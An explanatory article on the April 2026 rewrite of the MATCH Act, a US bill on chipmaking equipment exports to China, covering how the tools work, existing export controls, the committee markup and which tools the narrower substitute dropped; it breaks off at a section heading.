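# How the MATCH Act on chipmaking tool exports to China was scaled back in April 2026

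## What was the MATCH Act meant to do?

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China and to get the allied countries that make such equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to impose the same restrictions. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican representative from Washington State, introduced it as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026. Later that month he proposed replacing the whole text of this introduced bill with a narrower one, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 20 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the substitute and approved it on 22 April.

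The bill concerns the machines used to make chips. The United States already limited China's purchases of the most advanced AI chips, but chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, as Janet Egan and Michelle Nie note in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that a limit on chip sales affects what China can acquire today, while a limit on the tools affects what it can produce for years to come.

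### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits one layer at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a very thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it by shining light through a mask and shrinking the image with lenses. The fab then develops the resist, much like photographic film, which leaves a stencil. An etching tool, usually using a plasma of reactive gas, removes the film that the stencil doesn't cover. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times for a modern chip, with cleaning, heating and measuring in between.

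Making one chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Five companies hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and ASML of the Netherlands. ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete with one another in etching and deposition, and KLA makes inspection and measurement tools.

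Lithography limits how fine the pattern can be. The usual approximation is

R = k₁ × λ / NA

where R is half the distance between repeating lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV machine uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Water bends light more than air does, so the numerical aperture can rise from about 0.93 to 1.35, and the finest lines come out at about 38 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines change the light itself, to a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb light of that kind, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. It prints lines of about 13 nm in one exposure.

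ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. According to CNAS, the first Trump administration began working with the Dutch government in 2018 to block their sale to China. ASML reported no EUV sales to China from 2022 to 2024.

Immersion DUV machines can partly make up for the lack of EUV. A fab can split one dense layer over several exposures, with deposition and etching steps between them, to produce lines finer than the machine can print in one exposure. (Names such as "7 nm" label a generation of chips and no longer measure any particular feature, which is why a machine limited to 38 nm lines per exposure can make 7 nm chips.) The extra steps take time and cause more chips to fail. Still, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making chips at least as advanced as 7 nm for Huawei by 2023. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that reaching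 5 or 3 nm this way would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense. The need for this equipment is a reason for restrictions aimed at advanced chips to cover etching and deposition as well as lithography.

### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Where these require a licence, the exporter must apply to the Bureau before shipping, and the Bureau decides according to the licensing policy attached to the rule. It may judge applications case by case, refuse them unless the applicant shows a reason to approve (a presumption of denial), or refuse them all (a policy of denial).

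A licence requirement may therefore do little to restrict sales. The Bureau put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, but applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. One toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the Bureau approved 110 and denied 22, and that the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision.

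The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. The other main list, the Commerce Control List, gives each type of good an Export Control Classification Number. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. Numbers 3B001 and 3B002 cover more than three dozen tools needed only for advanced chip production, and the Bureau restricts their export to all of China. Numbers 3B993 and 3B994 cover tools that older production lines also need, and the Bureau requires a licence for these only when they are going to particular fabs.

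That difference between countrywide controls and end-use or end-user controls comes up throughout the dispute over the bill. A countrywide control applies to almost any buyer in China, whatever the buyer makes. An end-user control applies to named recipients, and an end-use control applies to a purpose, such as making advanced chips. The narrower controls let ordinary trade continue, so a fab making chips for washing machines can keep buying tools. But enforcing them requires knowing who the buyer really is and what it will do with the tool after delivery, and a tool sold for making washing-machine chips may also be able to make more advanced ones.

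Two further rules extend the regulations to goods made outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over an item made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out the principle. There are several such rules, each for a specific combination of items, destinations, buyers or uses. The one issued in December 2024 added chipmaking tools made abroad that contain components, such as chips, which nobody could produce without US technology. Since virtually every complex tool contains a chip, the rule could cover an enormous range of equipment, but 33 countries are exempt, including Japan and the Netherlands.

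Under the de minimis rule, by contrast, a foreign-made product is subject to US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. For some items the threshold is already zero, so any controlled American part is enough.

### The controls before April 2026

The US government at first targeted companies. It put Huawei on the Entity List during the first Trump administration, and in 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security used a foreign direct product rule to cover any firm making chips for Huawei with US technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

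The broader controls on technology began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau restricted advanced AI chips and certain tools essential for making advanced chips. It also limited what Americans could do to support such production in China. This limit covers the engineers who keep installed machines running. As of 2025, the thresholds for an advanced chip were 16 or 14 nm and below for processors, 128 layers or more for flash storage, and a set of density limits for working memory.

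American controls alone could not stop ASML or Tokyo Electron from selling tools to China. In 2023 the United States reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, and both countries introduced countrywide controls on certain advanced tools, including ASML's newer immersion DUV models. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added more tools to its countrywide list. In December 2024 it tightened the controls again, created export classifications 3B993 and 3B994, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List on the same day. The Bureau wrote that it had calibrated its controls since 2022 to restrict advanced production without much effect on global commercial supply chains, and acknowledged that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

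The pace of new controls then slowed. The second Trump administration added another 65 Chinese entities to the list in March and September 2025, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Bureau held back other measures during tariff talks with Beijing. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, finds no substantive update to the chip and equipment controls after December 2024. This is part of why Congress stepped in. The existing controls are agency rules, which an administration can loosen or tighten, and a statute would limit that choice.

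### The gap the sponsors saw

Much of the evidence behind the bill comes from a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, dated 7 October 2025. The committee obtained sales data from all five big toolmakers and found that China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024. That was 39 percent of the five companies' worldwide revenue and 66 percent more than China spent in 2022.

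These totals combine company fiscal years that do not quite coincide, and they count sales to facilities based in China, which may include foreign-owned ones. Some of the toolmakers also told the committee that sales to China jumped because customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, and the companies made up for it by shipping orders that Chinese buyers had placed in 2021 and 2022. Even so, the controls of October 2022 did not reduce the total. China's share of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

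The committee also looked at who was selling to companies already on a US restriction list at the time of the sale:

| Seller | Sales to restricted Chinese companies, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together | $786 million |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

The sales by Tokyo Electron and ASML had more than tripled since 2022. They were not necessarily illegal, and when the House Select Committee on the CCP published the report, it said it was not alleging any violation of US, Dutch or Japanese law. Some of the companies the report calls "restricted" appear only on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, and neither list bans exports. Most exports by Tokyo Electron and ASML also fall under Japanese and Dutch law, respectively.

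The sponsors had two complaints about this: American firms give up sales that foreign rivals then make, and China gets the machines no matter who profits. The first complaint fits Tokyo Electron, which competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition tools. It fits ASML poorly, because no American company makes lithography machines of this kind, and the committee itself describes ASML as effectively unchallenged by US toolmakers in its main business. The case against ASML's sales therefore has to rest on the second complaint, which is about security.

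The same imbalance applies to servicing. According to ChinaTalk, US toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. These machines need constant calibration and new parts, and both companies keep full-time staff at the fabs. Some experts think China's most advanced lines would stop within a year without that help. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because many of the service engineers are local hires who could keep doing the work for another employer. It expects spare parts to be the harder problem.

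The committee also objected to listing companies one by one. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to buyers that were on a list at the time fell by about $900 million. Over the same period, its sales to all the companies that would be on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee inferred that Lam may have moved business from restricted customers to substitutes that Washington had not yet listed. The sales figures alone cannot establish what Lam intended, but they show how much equipment companies can buy before they are listed.

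The committee recommended countrywide controls on chokepoint equipment, meaning tools and components that China cannot make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It wanted to try diplomacy with the allies first, and to use foreign direct product rules if that failed. The MATCH Act follows this outline closely. The committee had also suggested covering every tool able to handle 300 mm wafers, the standard size in modern fabs, but the introduced bill did not go that far. The bill was stricter on licences, with a policy of denial where the committee had proposed a presumption of denial.

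### Sponsors and design

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the China committee, was one of the bill's ten original cosponsors and cited the investigation in support of it. The others were the Republicans Rich McCormick, Bill Huizenga, Jefferson Shreve and Mike Lawler and the Democrats John Mannion, Jared Golden, Josh Riley, Maggie Goodlander and Suhas Subramanyam. Huizenga chairs the House subcommittee that oversees export controls. The American Institute of Physics's tracker page for the bill, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), shows 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors.

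In the Senate, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, announced a companion bill on 2 April, with Republican Jim Risch and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is dated 13 April, although several accounts give 2 April as the date of introduction in both chambers. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee as S. 4281.

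Baumgartner presented the bill as a way to make America and its allies "move in lockstep" (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). The introduced bill, the substitute and the Senate bill all pursue this goal through the same three steps.

**Identify the tools and factories.** After enactment, officials led by the Commerce and State Departments review which equipment counts as chokepoint equipment and which factories should be listed facilities, to which the bill restricts nearly all supplies. For equipment, they consider whether any "country of concern" (including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia) makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate bill, a tool is comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside those countries, weighing cost, speed,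 reliability and precision, would be indifferent between it and the market leader's tool or would prefer it. A Chinese machine that works, but more slowly or with more breakdowns, would therefore not take the Western product off the list.

**Negotiate with the allies.** The same officials immediately start talks with each allied supplier country, meaning any country that makes chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern. They seek countrywide controls on that equipment, or other measures with the same practical effect. They also seek licence requirements for goods going to listed facilities and for servicing the machines there.

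**Impose US controls where the allies do not match them.** The officials report to Congress on which allies have acted, by a deadline that falls some months after enactment and differs between the versions. By the same date, the United States must have its own chokepoint equipment under countrywide controls. If an ally's controls fall short, the Commerce Department then extends US controls to equipment from that country. It can claim jurisdiction over the machines directly or restrict what foreign manufacturers may do with American components. ASML, for instance, gets light sources for its DUV machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

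In both the introduced bill and the substitute, the third step covers any goods that are, or can be made, subject to the US regulations, including foreign products with any controlled American content. An ally can escape the US controls by adopting equivalent ones, but the US controls return if the ally later weakens its own.

ChinaTalk describes the bill as carving export controls into stone. In both House texts, though, the whole Act lapses five years after enactment.

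## When was the bill rewritten, and what did the committee approve?

Baumgartner had a narrower version of the MATCH Act ready by 16 April 2026, two weeks after he introduced the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the new text on 22 April, amended it once more, and approved it by 36 votes to 8.

### The drafts

An early House draft of the bill, on the website of Democratic cosponsor Maggie Goodlander, is stamped 27 March and has blanks for the sponsor's name and the bill number. Baumgartner introduced the bill six days later. The House referred it to the Foreign Affairs Committee, on which he sits (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 8170*, 2026, p. 1).

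On 16 April, Karen Freifeld of Reuters described a draft that Baumgartner was offering to replace his original bill. It dropped many of the earlier restrictions, including countrywide limits on cryogenic etching tools, which etch the wafer at very low temperatures. It kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines. It also kept a ban on foreign sales to three Chinese companies, SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, but only for facilities that Washington already bars from using American tools. Foreign firms would need a licence to service machines in those facilities, but the draft no longer set a policy of denying their applications.

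ASML declined to comment to Reuters, and the three Chinese companies did not respond. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the United States of coercing other countries into a "technological blockade".

The substitute that the U.S. House of Representatives posted for the committee meeting is stamped 8:58 a.m. on Monday 20 April. Its metadata also include the date 14 April and the label "Discussion Draft". The rewrite was probably under way by then, although that date may only record when a drafter created the file. A code at the foot of each page ends in a 6, apparently a version number, so there may have been several earlier drafts.

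The draft that Freifeld saw may differ from the posted text, which is stamped four days after her report. All the changes she described appear in the posted version, at least in substance, but the wording may have changed. Freifeld named the three Chinese chipmakers, while the substitute identifies them only by citing a section of a 2022 defence law. Her report is good evidence that Baumgartner had made the main cuts by 16 April, but it doesn't establish the details of the text that went to the committee.

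### How a sponsor replaces his own bill

After a House member introduces a bill, changing its text requires an amendment. The member could introduce a new bill instead, but it would get a new number, go through referral again, and need its cosponsors to sign up a second time.

An amendment in the nature of a substitute avoids all this by replacing the whole text of a bill, whereas an ordinary amendment changes particular words or sections. Baumgartner's begins with the instruction to "strike all after the enacting clause" (the formula that opens every act of Congress), followed by a complete new bill. The number H.R. 8170 and the list of cosponsors stay the same.

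Committees often revise bills by replacing the whole text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists 22 bills that the committee approved that day. Nine had a substitute for the whole text, and in seven of those cases the bill's own sponsor offered it. Baumgartner's use of a substitute is therefore not, by itself, evidence that he was backing down.

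The rewrite makes the list of cosponsors harder to interpret. Members who signed on 2 April cosponsored the broader bill, and they are still listed as cosponsors of the narrower one whether or not they prefer it.

### The meeting of 22 April

Committees debate and amend bills at meetings called markups. The notice for the April 22 markup, the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Markup of Various Measures 4.22.26* (2026), listed 23 bills. One of them, on space exploration and the Artemis Accords, is not in the committee's summary of the meeting. Most of the others dealt with export controls, including bills to increase penalties for violations, place more enforcement officers abroad and protect whistleblowers. The day before the markup, FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, endorsed 15 of the export control bills,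 including the MATCH Act.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from the substitute as though it were the original MATCH Act. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered an amendment to it and then withdrew it. Baumgartner also offered an amendment to his own substitute. The committee adopted that amendment by voice vote, with no record of how each member voted, and then approved the amended bill.

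Because of that last amendment, the committee text is not quite the same as the text of 20 April. The summary links to Baumgartner's and Perry's amendments but does not describe them, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement of the result, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), does not mention them. Committees commonly use voice votes for technical corrections and for changes that members have already agreed on, so Baumgartner's amendment is more likely to be modest than sweeping. The bill is built around deadlines, though, so changing even one number could matter.

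The MATCH Act received eight votes against, more than most of the other bills. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, ten of the 22 bills passed with no votes against. Only two met more opposition: a restriction on exports related to synthetic biology, which passed 30 to 14, and a bill allowing the State, Defense and Energy departments to propose export control rules, which passed 25 to 19.

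The summary gives totals without names, but other votes that day suggest how the parties voted. Members split 25 to 19 twice, on the bill about proposing rules and on a Democratic amendment that failed, probably along party lines both times. If so, and if the same 44 members voted on the MATCH Act, at least 17 of the 25 Republicans and 11 of the 19 Democrats supported it.

The vote totals don't show why eight members voted no or which version the majority preferred. Some opponents may have thought the bill too hard on allies or industry, and others may have thought the rewritten text too weak. The summary records no vote between the introduced bill and the substitute, so a member who preferred the original could still have voted for the narrower bill as better than nothing.

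### What supporters and opponents said

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's announcement that the bill would limit China's access to the most critical machines and parts for making advanced chips. Without them, he said, China "can't make their own chips" and probably won't be able to for years.

Mast's claim is too strong if taken literally, because SMIC was already making 7 nm chips by 2023 with machines that the bill would not remove from its factories. The claim holds better for the machines themselves. If China cannot yet build equivalents, cutting off new machines and servicing for old ones would limit how many advanced chips it can make.

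The announcement also includes a statement from Baumgartner about closing "back doors" in the controls. He does not explain the rewrite in it. The statement appears to repeat the one his office issued on 2 April, so it shows how he presented the bill as introduced.

At the meeting, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the committee, said that the first Trump administration had obtained a signed, "ironclad" agreement from the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). He said the Biden administration then restricted American exports and trusted the allies to follow, but they did not. Foreign companies, he said, were now selling China the same tools that American companies could not, often with American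 software and components inside. The bill would make the administration seek another signed agreement. If the allies refused, the United States would control the American technology in their machines.

Parts of this account don't match the record. The Netherlands and Japan did follow the Biden administration to some extent by adopting controls after the 2023 agreement. A better-founded complaint is that these controls were narrower than the American ones, particularly on servicing. McCaul also named Tokyo Electron alongside ASML as a maker of advanced lithography machines, though these are not Tokyo Electron's main business.

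His description of the bill was incomplete too. He presented it as a demand that the allies match existing controls on American equipment. The substitute also adds a new countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines, which no American company makes.

In his speech, McCaul told the committee that the bill set a "150-day deadline" for the talks with allies. That was the deadline in the bill as introduced, but the substitute of 20 April allows 240 days. McCaul may have been describing the earlier version, or Baumgartner's unexplained amendment may have restored the shorter deadline.

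The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*, an article on China's response to the markup, also gives 150 days. But its figures probably come from the introduced bill, because it also describes a ban on servicing existing machines, whereas the substitute requires a licence for servicing. The article is therefore weak support for the second explanation, and McCaul's remark alone does not show that the committee changed the deadline.

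McCaul also spoke for his own bill, which the committee approved 43 to 1. It concerns "is informed" letters, private notices from the Bureau of Industry and Security telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. A competitor that receives no letter can go on selling. McCaul called such letters "shadow regulations" and wanted the Bureau to turn them into public rules. Under the MATCH substitute, the Bureau would also send "is informed" letters to the heads of the foreign toolmakers when the Commerce Department extended US controls to equipment from an allied country. These letters would explain the new regulations and the penalties for breaking them.

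In *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*, published by the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar welcomed the vote and thanked both Mast and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Moolenaar's investigation had supplied much of the case for the bill. The week before the vote, his committee had published another report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, which recommended passing the MATCH Act. The report came out around the time of the rewrite, so the recommendation could refer to either version of the bill.

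Moolenaar's statement describes the bill as prohibiting the sale of the most essential chipmaking equipment to any country of concern. The substitute sets only a presumption of denial for such sales, and its countrywide controls exempt existing factories in China that belong to companies based outside the countries of concern.

The clearest objections came from outside the committee. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the day's bills would likely face resistance from the White House and industry, both of which had already raised concerns about new limits on chip tools. It also contrasted the growing support in Congress for restrictions with the Trump administration's reluctance to impose significant new ones. China's commerce ministry warned that the legislation would "severely disrupt" global semiconductor supply chains,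 The Next Web reported.

### The bill's status after the vote

The committee's vote advanced the substitute but did not make it law. The bill's page on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50, *HR8170* (2026), gives the outcome as "Ordered to be Reported in the Nature of a Substitute (Amended)". After such an order, a committee still has to file its written report with the House. The House then prints the committee's version as a new edition of the bill, and its leaders can schedule a vote. The AIP's tracker, as archived on 10 June, showed no action after 22 April.

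Until the House prints that new edition, anyone who looks up H.R. 8170 by number is likely to find the text of 2 April. The substitute is filed separately, with the papers for the committee meeting. This helps explain why descriptions of the broader bill continued to circulate after the rewrite. BillTrack50 shows the committee's vote on the same page as an automated summary of the introduced bill. That summary still includes the policy of denial that the substitute removed.

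## Which chipmaking tools were dropped from the countrywide restrictions?

The substitute no longer names three kinds of tool that the introduced bill would have restricted throughout China: cryogenic etching machines, machines for making through-silicon vias (vertical wires that connect stacked chips), and machines that deposit cobalt. It also leaves out all but one entry of classification number 3B993, which covers tools that older production lines also use. But some of this equipment stays restricted under other entries, and parts of the definition became stricter.

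### The two definitions

Both texts define chokepoint equipment by a general test and a minimum list. Officials apply the test by deciding whether any country of concern makes comparable equipment in high volume. Congress declares everything on the list to be chokepoint equipment.

In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 2 April, this list had three parts:

- equipment, materials and software that already needed an export licence for any destination in a country of concern
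- four kinds of tool "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics": immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etchers, machines that deposit cobalt, and machines that etch through-silicon vias or deposit material in them (overlay is how accurately a lithography machine lines up one layer with the next)
- everything under 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless officials determined that a particular item was not chokepoint equipment

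The phrase about performance made the second part very broad. It would have restricted the oldest and slowest machine of each kind as well as the newest. A named tool would have stayed on the list even if a Chinese company already made a comparable one. This breadth was intentional for at least some of the tools. The Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner announced that the ban would cover immersion DUV and cryogenic etch tools "for advanced and legacy chips". Legacy chips are the older types found in cars and appliances. The announcement's summary of this ban didn't mention via or cobalt tools, and their removal two weeks later attracted less attention.

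The substitute that the U.S. House of Representatives posted for the committee meeting has no list of named tools. It keeps 3B001 and 3B002 in full, along with the 3B993 entry for immersion DUV machines. It also includes equipment, software and parts that already need a licence from the United States or an ally, if the licensing policy is a presumption of denial. It no longer covers materials, but it would leave existing US rules on them in place, such as the licence requirement for sending China the light-sensitive resists used in EUV lithography.

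The main cuts probably passed through the committee unchanged. Baumgartner's last amendment, on 22 April, may have changed the definition again, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill that he drafted in June, lists the same three classification numbers with the same limit on 3B993.

### Cryogenic etching

Cryogenic etching is mainly useful for making 3D NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and data centres. This memory stacks its cells in layers. The fab first deposits the whole stack, which can have hundreds of alternating films, and then etches a vast number of narrow holes from top to bottom. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer.

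Each hole is roughly 100 nm wide and several micrometres deep, so its depth may be more than fifty times its width. Little of the reactive gas reaches the bottom, and some of it attacks the walls on the way down, which makes the hole bulge or taper. Cooling the wafer to well below freezing slows the unwanted reactions on the walls and makes more gas settle at the bottom, which speeds up the etching. A fab with this equipment can etch taller stacks and fit more memory on each chip. Freifeld names Lam Research and Tokyo Electron as the makers.

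*The Commerce Control List* (2026), as published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition, has no chipmaking equipment entry that refers to low-temperature etching. One entry covers "cryogenic wafer probing", which means testing devices near absolute zero. The list describes etching machines by their hardware and the shapes they can cut, so a cryogenic etching machine may or may not fall under 3B001. This edition dates from August 2026, while the substitute uses the entries in force on 1 January, so details may differ.

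The closest entry in 3B001 covers machines for directional plasma etching that have pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. A cryogenic machine would stay under the countrywide control under this entry only if it had all three features.

3B993 matches the job itself more closely. It covers machines that etch insulating films and can make holes less than 100 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, if the machines have pulsed power and fast gas valves. For holes under 40 nm wide, a machine is covered even without those features. The substitute leaves out both of these entries. Cutting back 3B993 and removing the words "cryogenic etch equipment" together free much of this equipment from the proposed countrywide control.

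The existing narrower controls remain. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* argues that the concession is smaller than it appears because US rules already restrict cryogenic etch tools going to advanced fabs, including those making flash with 128 layers or more. The argument is a good one for Lam, because fabs gain more from cryogenic etching as they build taller stacks, so the Chinese factories with the most use for it are largely those the rules already cover.

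It works less well for Tokyo Electron. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule required licences for foreign-made 3B993 tools when specially marked companies on the Entity List were involved, and generally exempted shipments from countries such as Japan. The introduced bill would have required Japan to match a countrywide control or face an American one. The substitute puts similar pressure on Japan over sales to listed facilities, but a Chinese fab that is not a listed facility could keep buying Japanese cryogenic etch tools unless Japan itself objected. The concession therefore mostly affects buyers that Washington has not identified as advanced chipmakers. Some may be ordinary customers, while others may be fronts for restricted companies or may start making advanced chips later.

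The substitute puts everything in 3B001 and 3B002 under countrywide controls, so Tom's Hardware is wrong about that version when it describes immersion DUV machines as the only equipment left under the countrywide ban.

### Through-silicon vias and cobalt

A through-silicon via is a copper wire that runs vertically through a chip. Stacked chips exchange data through thousands of these short connections. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI processor, is a stack of memory chips connected in this way. The United States restricted exports of certain HBM in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security described its capacity and bandwidth as necessary for advanced AI models. To make its own HBM instead of importing it, China needs tools that make through-silicon vias.

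To make a via, the fab etches a deep hole in the silicon, lines it with an insulator and a thin metal barrier, and fills it with copper. It then grinds the wafer thin and etches the back to expose the ends of the copper, a step called via reveal. Applied Materials and Lam both sell equipment for this process.

3B001 already covers the more capable via etching machines, according to the eCFR. One entry applies to machines that etch silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, with depth varying by no more than 2 percent across the wafer. Another covers certain via reveal machines that can detect when the wires are exposed. All these machines need a licence for any buyer in China and would remain chokepoint equipment under the substitute.

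But an entry covers a machine only if the machine meets every condition in it. A via etcher that worked at 6 micrometres a minute would not meet the first condition, even if a Chinese fab could use it to make HBM at a somewhat higher cost. The introduced bill's wording would have prevented toolmakers from designing machines to stay just below the thresholds. It would also have restricted tools for much more ordinary products, such as the many camera sensors that contain vias.

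Via deposition is a larger omission. No entry in 3B001 names the tools that line vias or fill them with copper. A few might qualify under entries for particular metals and processes, but ordinary copper plating is not listed. Of the equipment dropped from the introduced bill, via deposition tools are probably the least covered by existing countrywide controls.

Cobalt matters more for processors than for memory. As copper wires get narrower, the barrier around them takes up more of the space, and the current can gradually push copper atoms out of place. Fabs therefore use cobalt for some of the smallest contacts and as a thin lining or cap on copper wires. Applied Materials has sold cobalt deposition equipment for these uses since the 2010s.

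3B001 already covers most of these advanced uses. Its entries include cobalt plating, chemical vapour deposition of cobalt as a fill metal, and several machines that combine cobalt deposition with other steps. They do not cover a simpler machine that only sputters cobalt onto a wafer (knocking atoms off a solid target so they land on the surface). Fabs have long used such machines to make the contacts of much older chips, so for cobalt, the deletion mostly exempts older technology from the countrywide restrictions.

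| Named in the introduced bill | Still covered by 3B001 | Outside 3B001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic etch | Machines with the pulsed power, fast valves and 20-element wafer holder | Other cryogenic etchers, including many suited to 3D NAND |
| Through-silicon via etch | Fast, uniform machines for deep vias; certain via reveal machines | Slower, less uniform or shallower etching |
| Through-silicon via deposition | Nothing by name | Most lining and copper filling tools |
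| Cobalt deposition | Plating, chemical vapour deposition of fill metal, several combined processes | Simple sputtering machines |

The substitute would be stricter than current policy for equipment in the middle column. The Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications for most of these tools case by case if its end-use controls do not apply, for instance because the buyer makes only older chips. Under the substitute, applications to supply such a buyer would face a presumption of denial, unless the buyer was an existing foreign-owned factory.

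### The rest of 3B993

Narrowing 3B993 dropped more kinds of equipment from the countrywide restrictions than deleting the named tools did. According to the eCFR, 3B993 includes machines for implanting atoms in the silicon, etching, deposition, lithography, heating, cleaning and inspection. The substitute keeps only the lithography entry for immersion DUV machines.

One of the omitted entries covers machines that inspect patterned wafers for defects of 21 nm or smaller, which is close to KLA's core business. Another covers upgrades that increase the hourly output of an immersion DUV machine by more than 1 percent. A fab could use such an upgrade to process more wafers without buying another lithography machine.

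The introduced bill would have added 3B993 to the countrywide controls by default, but officials could have exempted many of its entries, and an administration reluctant to impose new controls might well have done so. Dropping 3B993 therefore removed a lot from the bill's text, but nobody can tell how much of it would have ended up under countrywide controls. The introduced bill gave officials no power to exempt cryogenic etch, via and cobalt tools.

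Under the substitute, officials can still restore any of this equipment to the countrywide restrictions by finding that it passes the general test. They must review the market within 90 days of enactment and then every year for five years. If they concluded that no country of concern made comparable cryogenic etchers in volume, those machines would become chokepoint equipment again. But in the review, officials are to identify equipment that "warrant[s] export controls" on security grounds, a qualification that was not in the introduced bill. They could therefore argue that a tool passed the market test but still did not need restricting.

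The general test also became less rigid. The introduced bill based it on China's capabilities on the day of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not have taken a tool off the list. The substitute sets no date, so officials can drop a tool once China catches up.

### What became stricter

The substitute removed officials' power to exempt items in 3B001 and 3B002. This matters less than it might seem, because the introduced bill also covered, with no exemptions, all equipment that already needed a licence for China, including the tools in 3B001 and 3B002. A toolmaker could have argued that the specific power to exempt took priority over this general rule, but the substitute rules that argument out.

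It also fixes the contents of these classification numbers as of 1 January 2026. The introduced bill used the date of enactment, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could have narrowed the bill by removing entries from its own list before then. But entries added after 1 January do not count automatically.

Equipment that needs a licence from an ally now explicitly counts too. If Japan required a licence for a particular etcher throughout China and normally refused it, that etcher would be chokepoint equipment even if American rules did not cover it. Equipment would not count on this basis if the allied government judged each application on its merits.

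The same clause adds "subsystems, parts, and components", but its grammar is ambiguous. It could cover only parts that need a licence themselves, or every part that goes into a licensed machine, however simple. The first reading is more plausible because the plural verb "require" fits the long list of items better than the singular "equipment" just before it. The second reading would give a regulator much broader power.

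This clause is also ambiguous because it refers to licences for any destination in "a country of concern", and Russia and Iran are on that list along with China. Taken literally, a tool that the United States refuses to license for Russia would be chokepoint equipment for China as well. That could bring back much of what Baumgartner removed, which is very unlikely to have been the aim. The June version from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves out the whole clause, so it no longer automatically includes equipment licensed by allies.

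### The review of components

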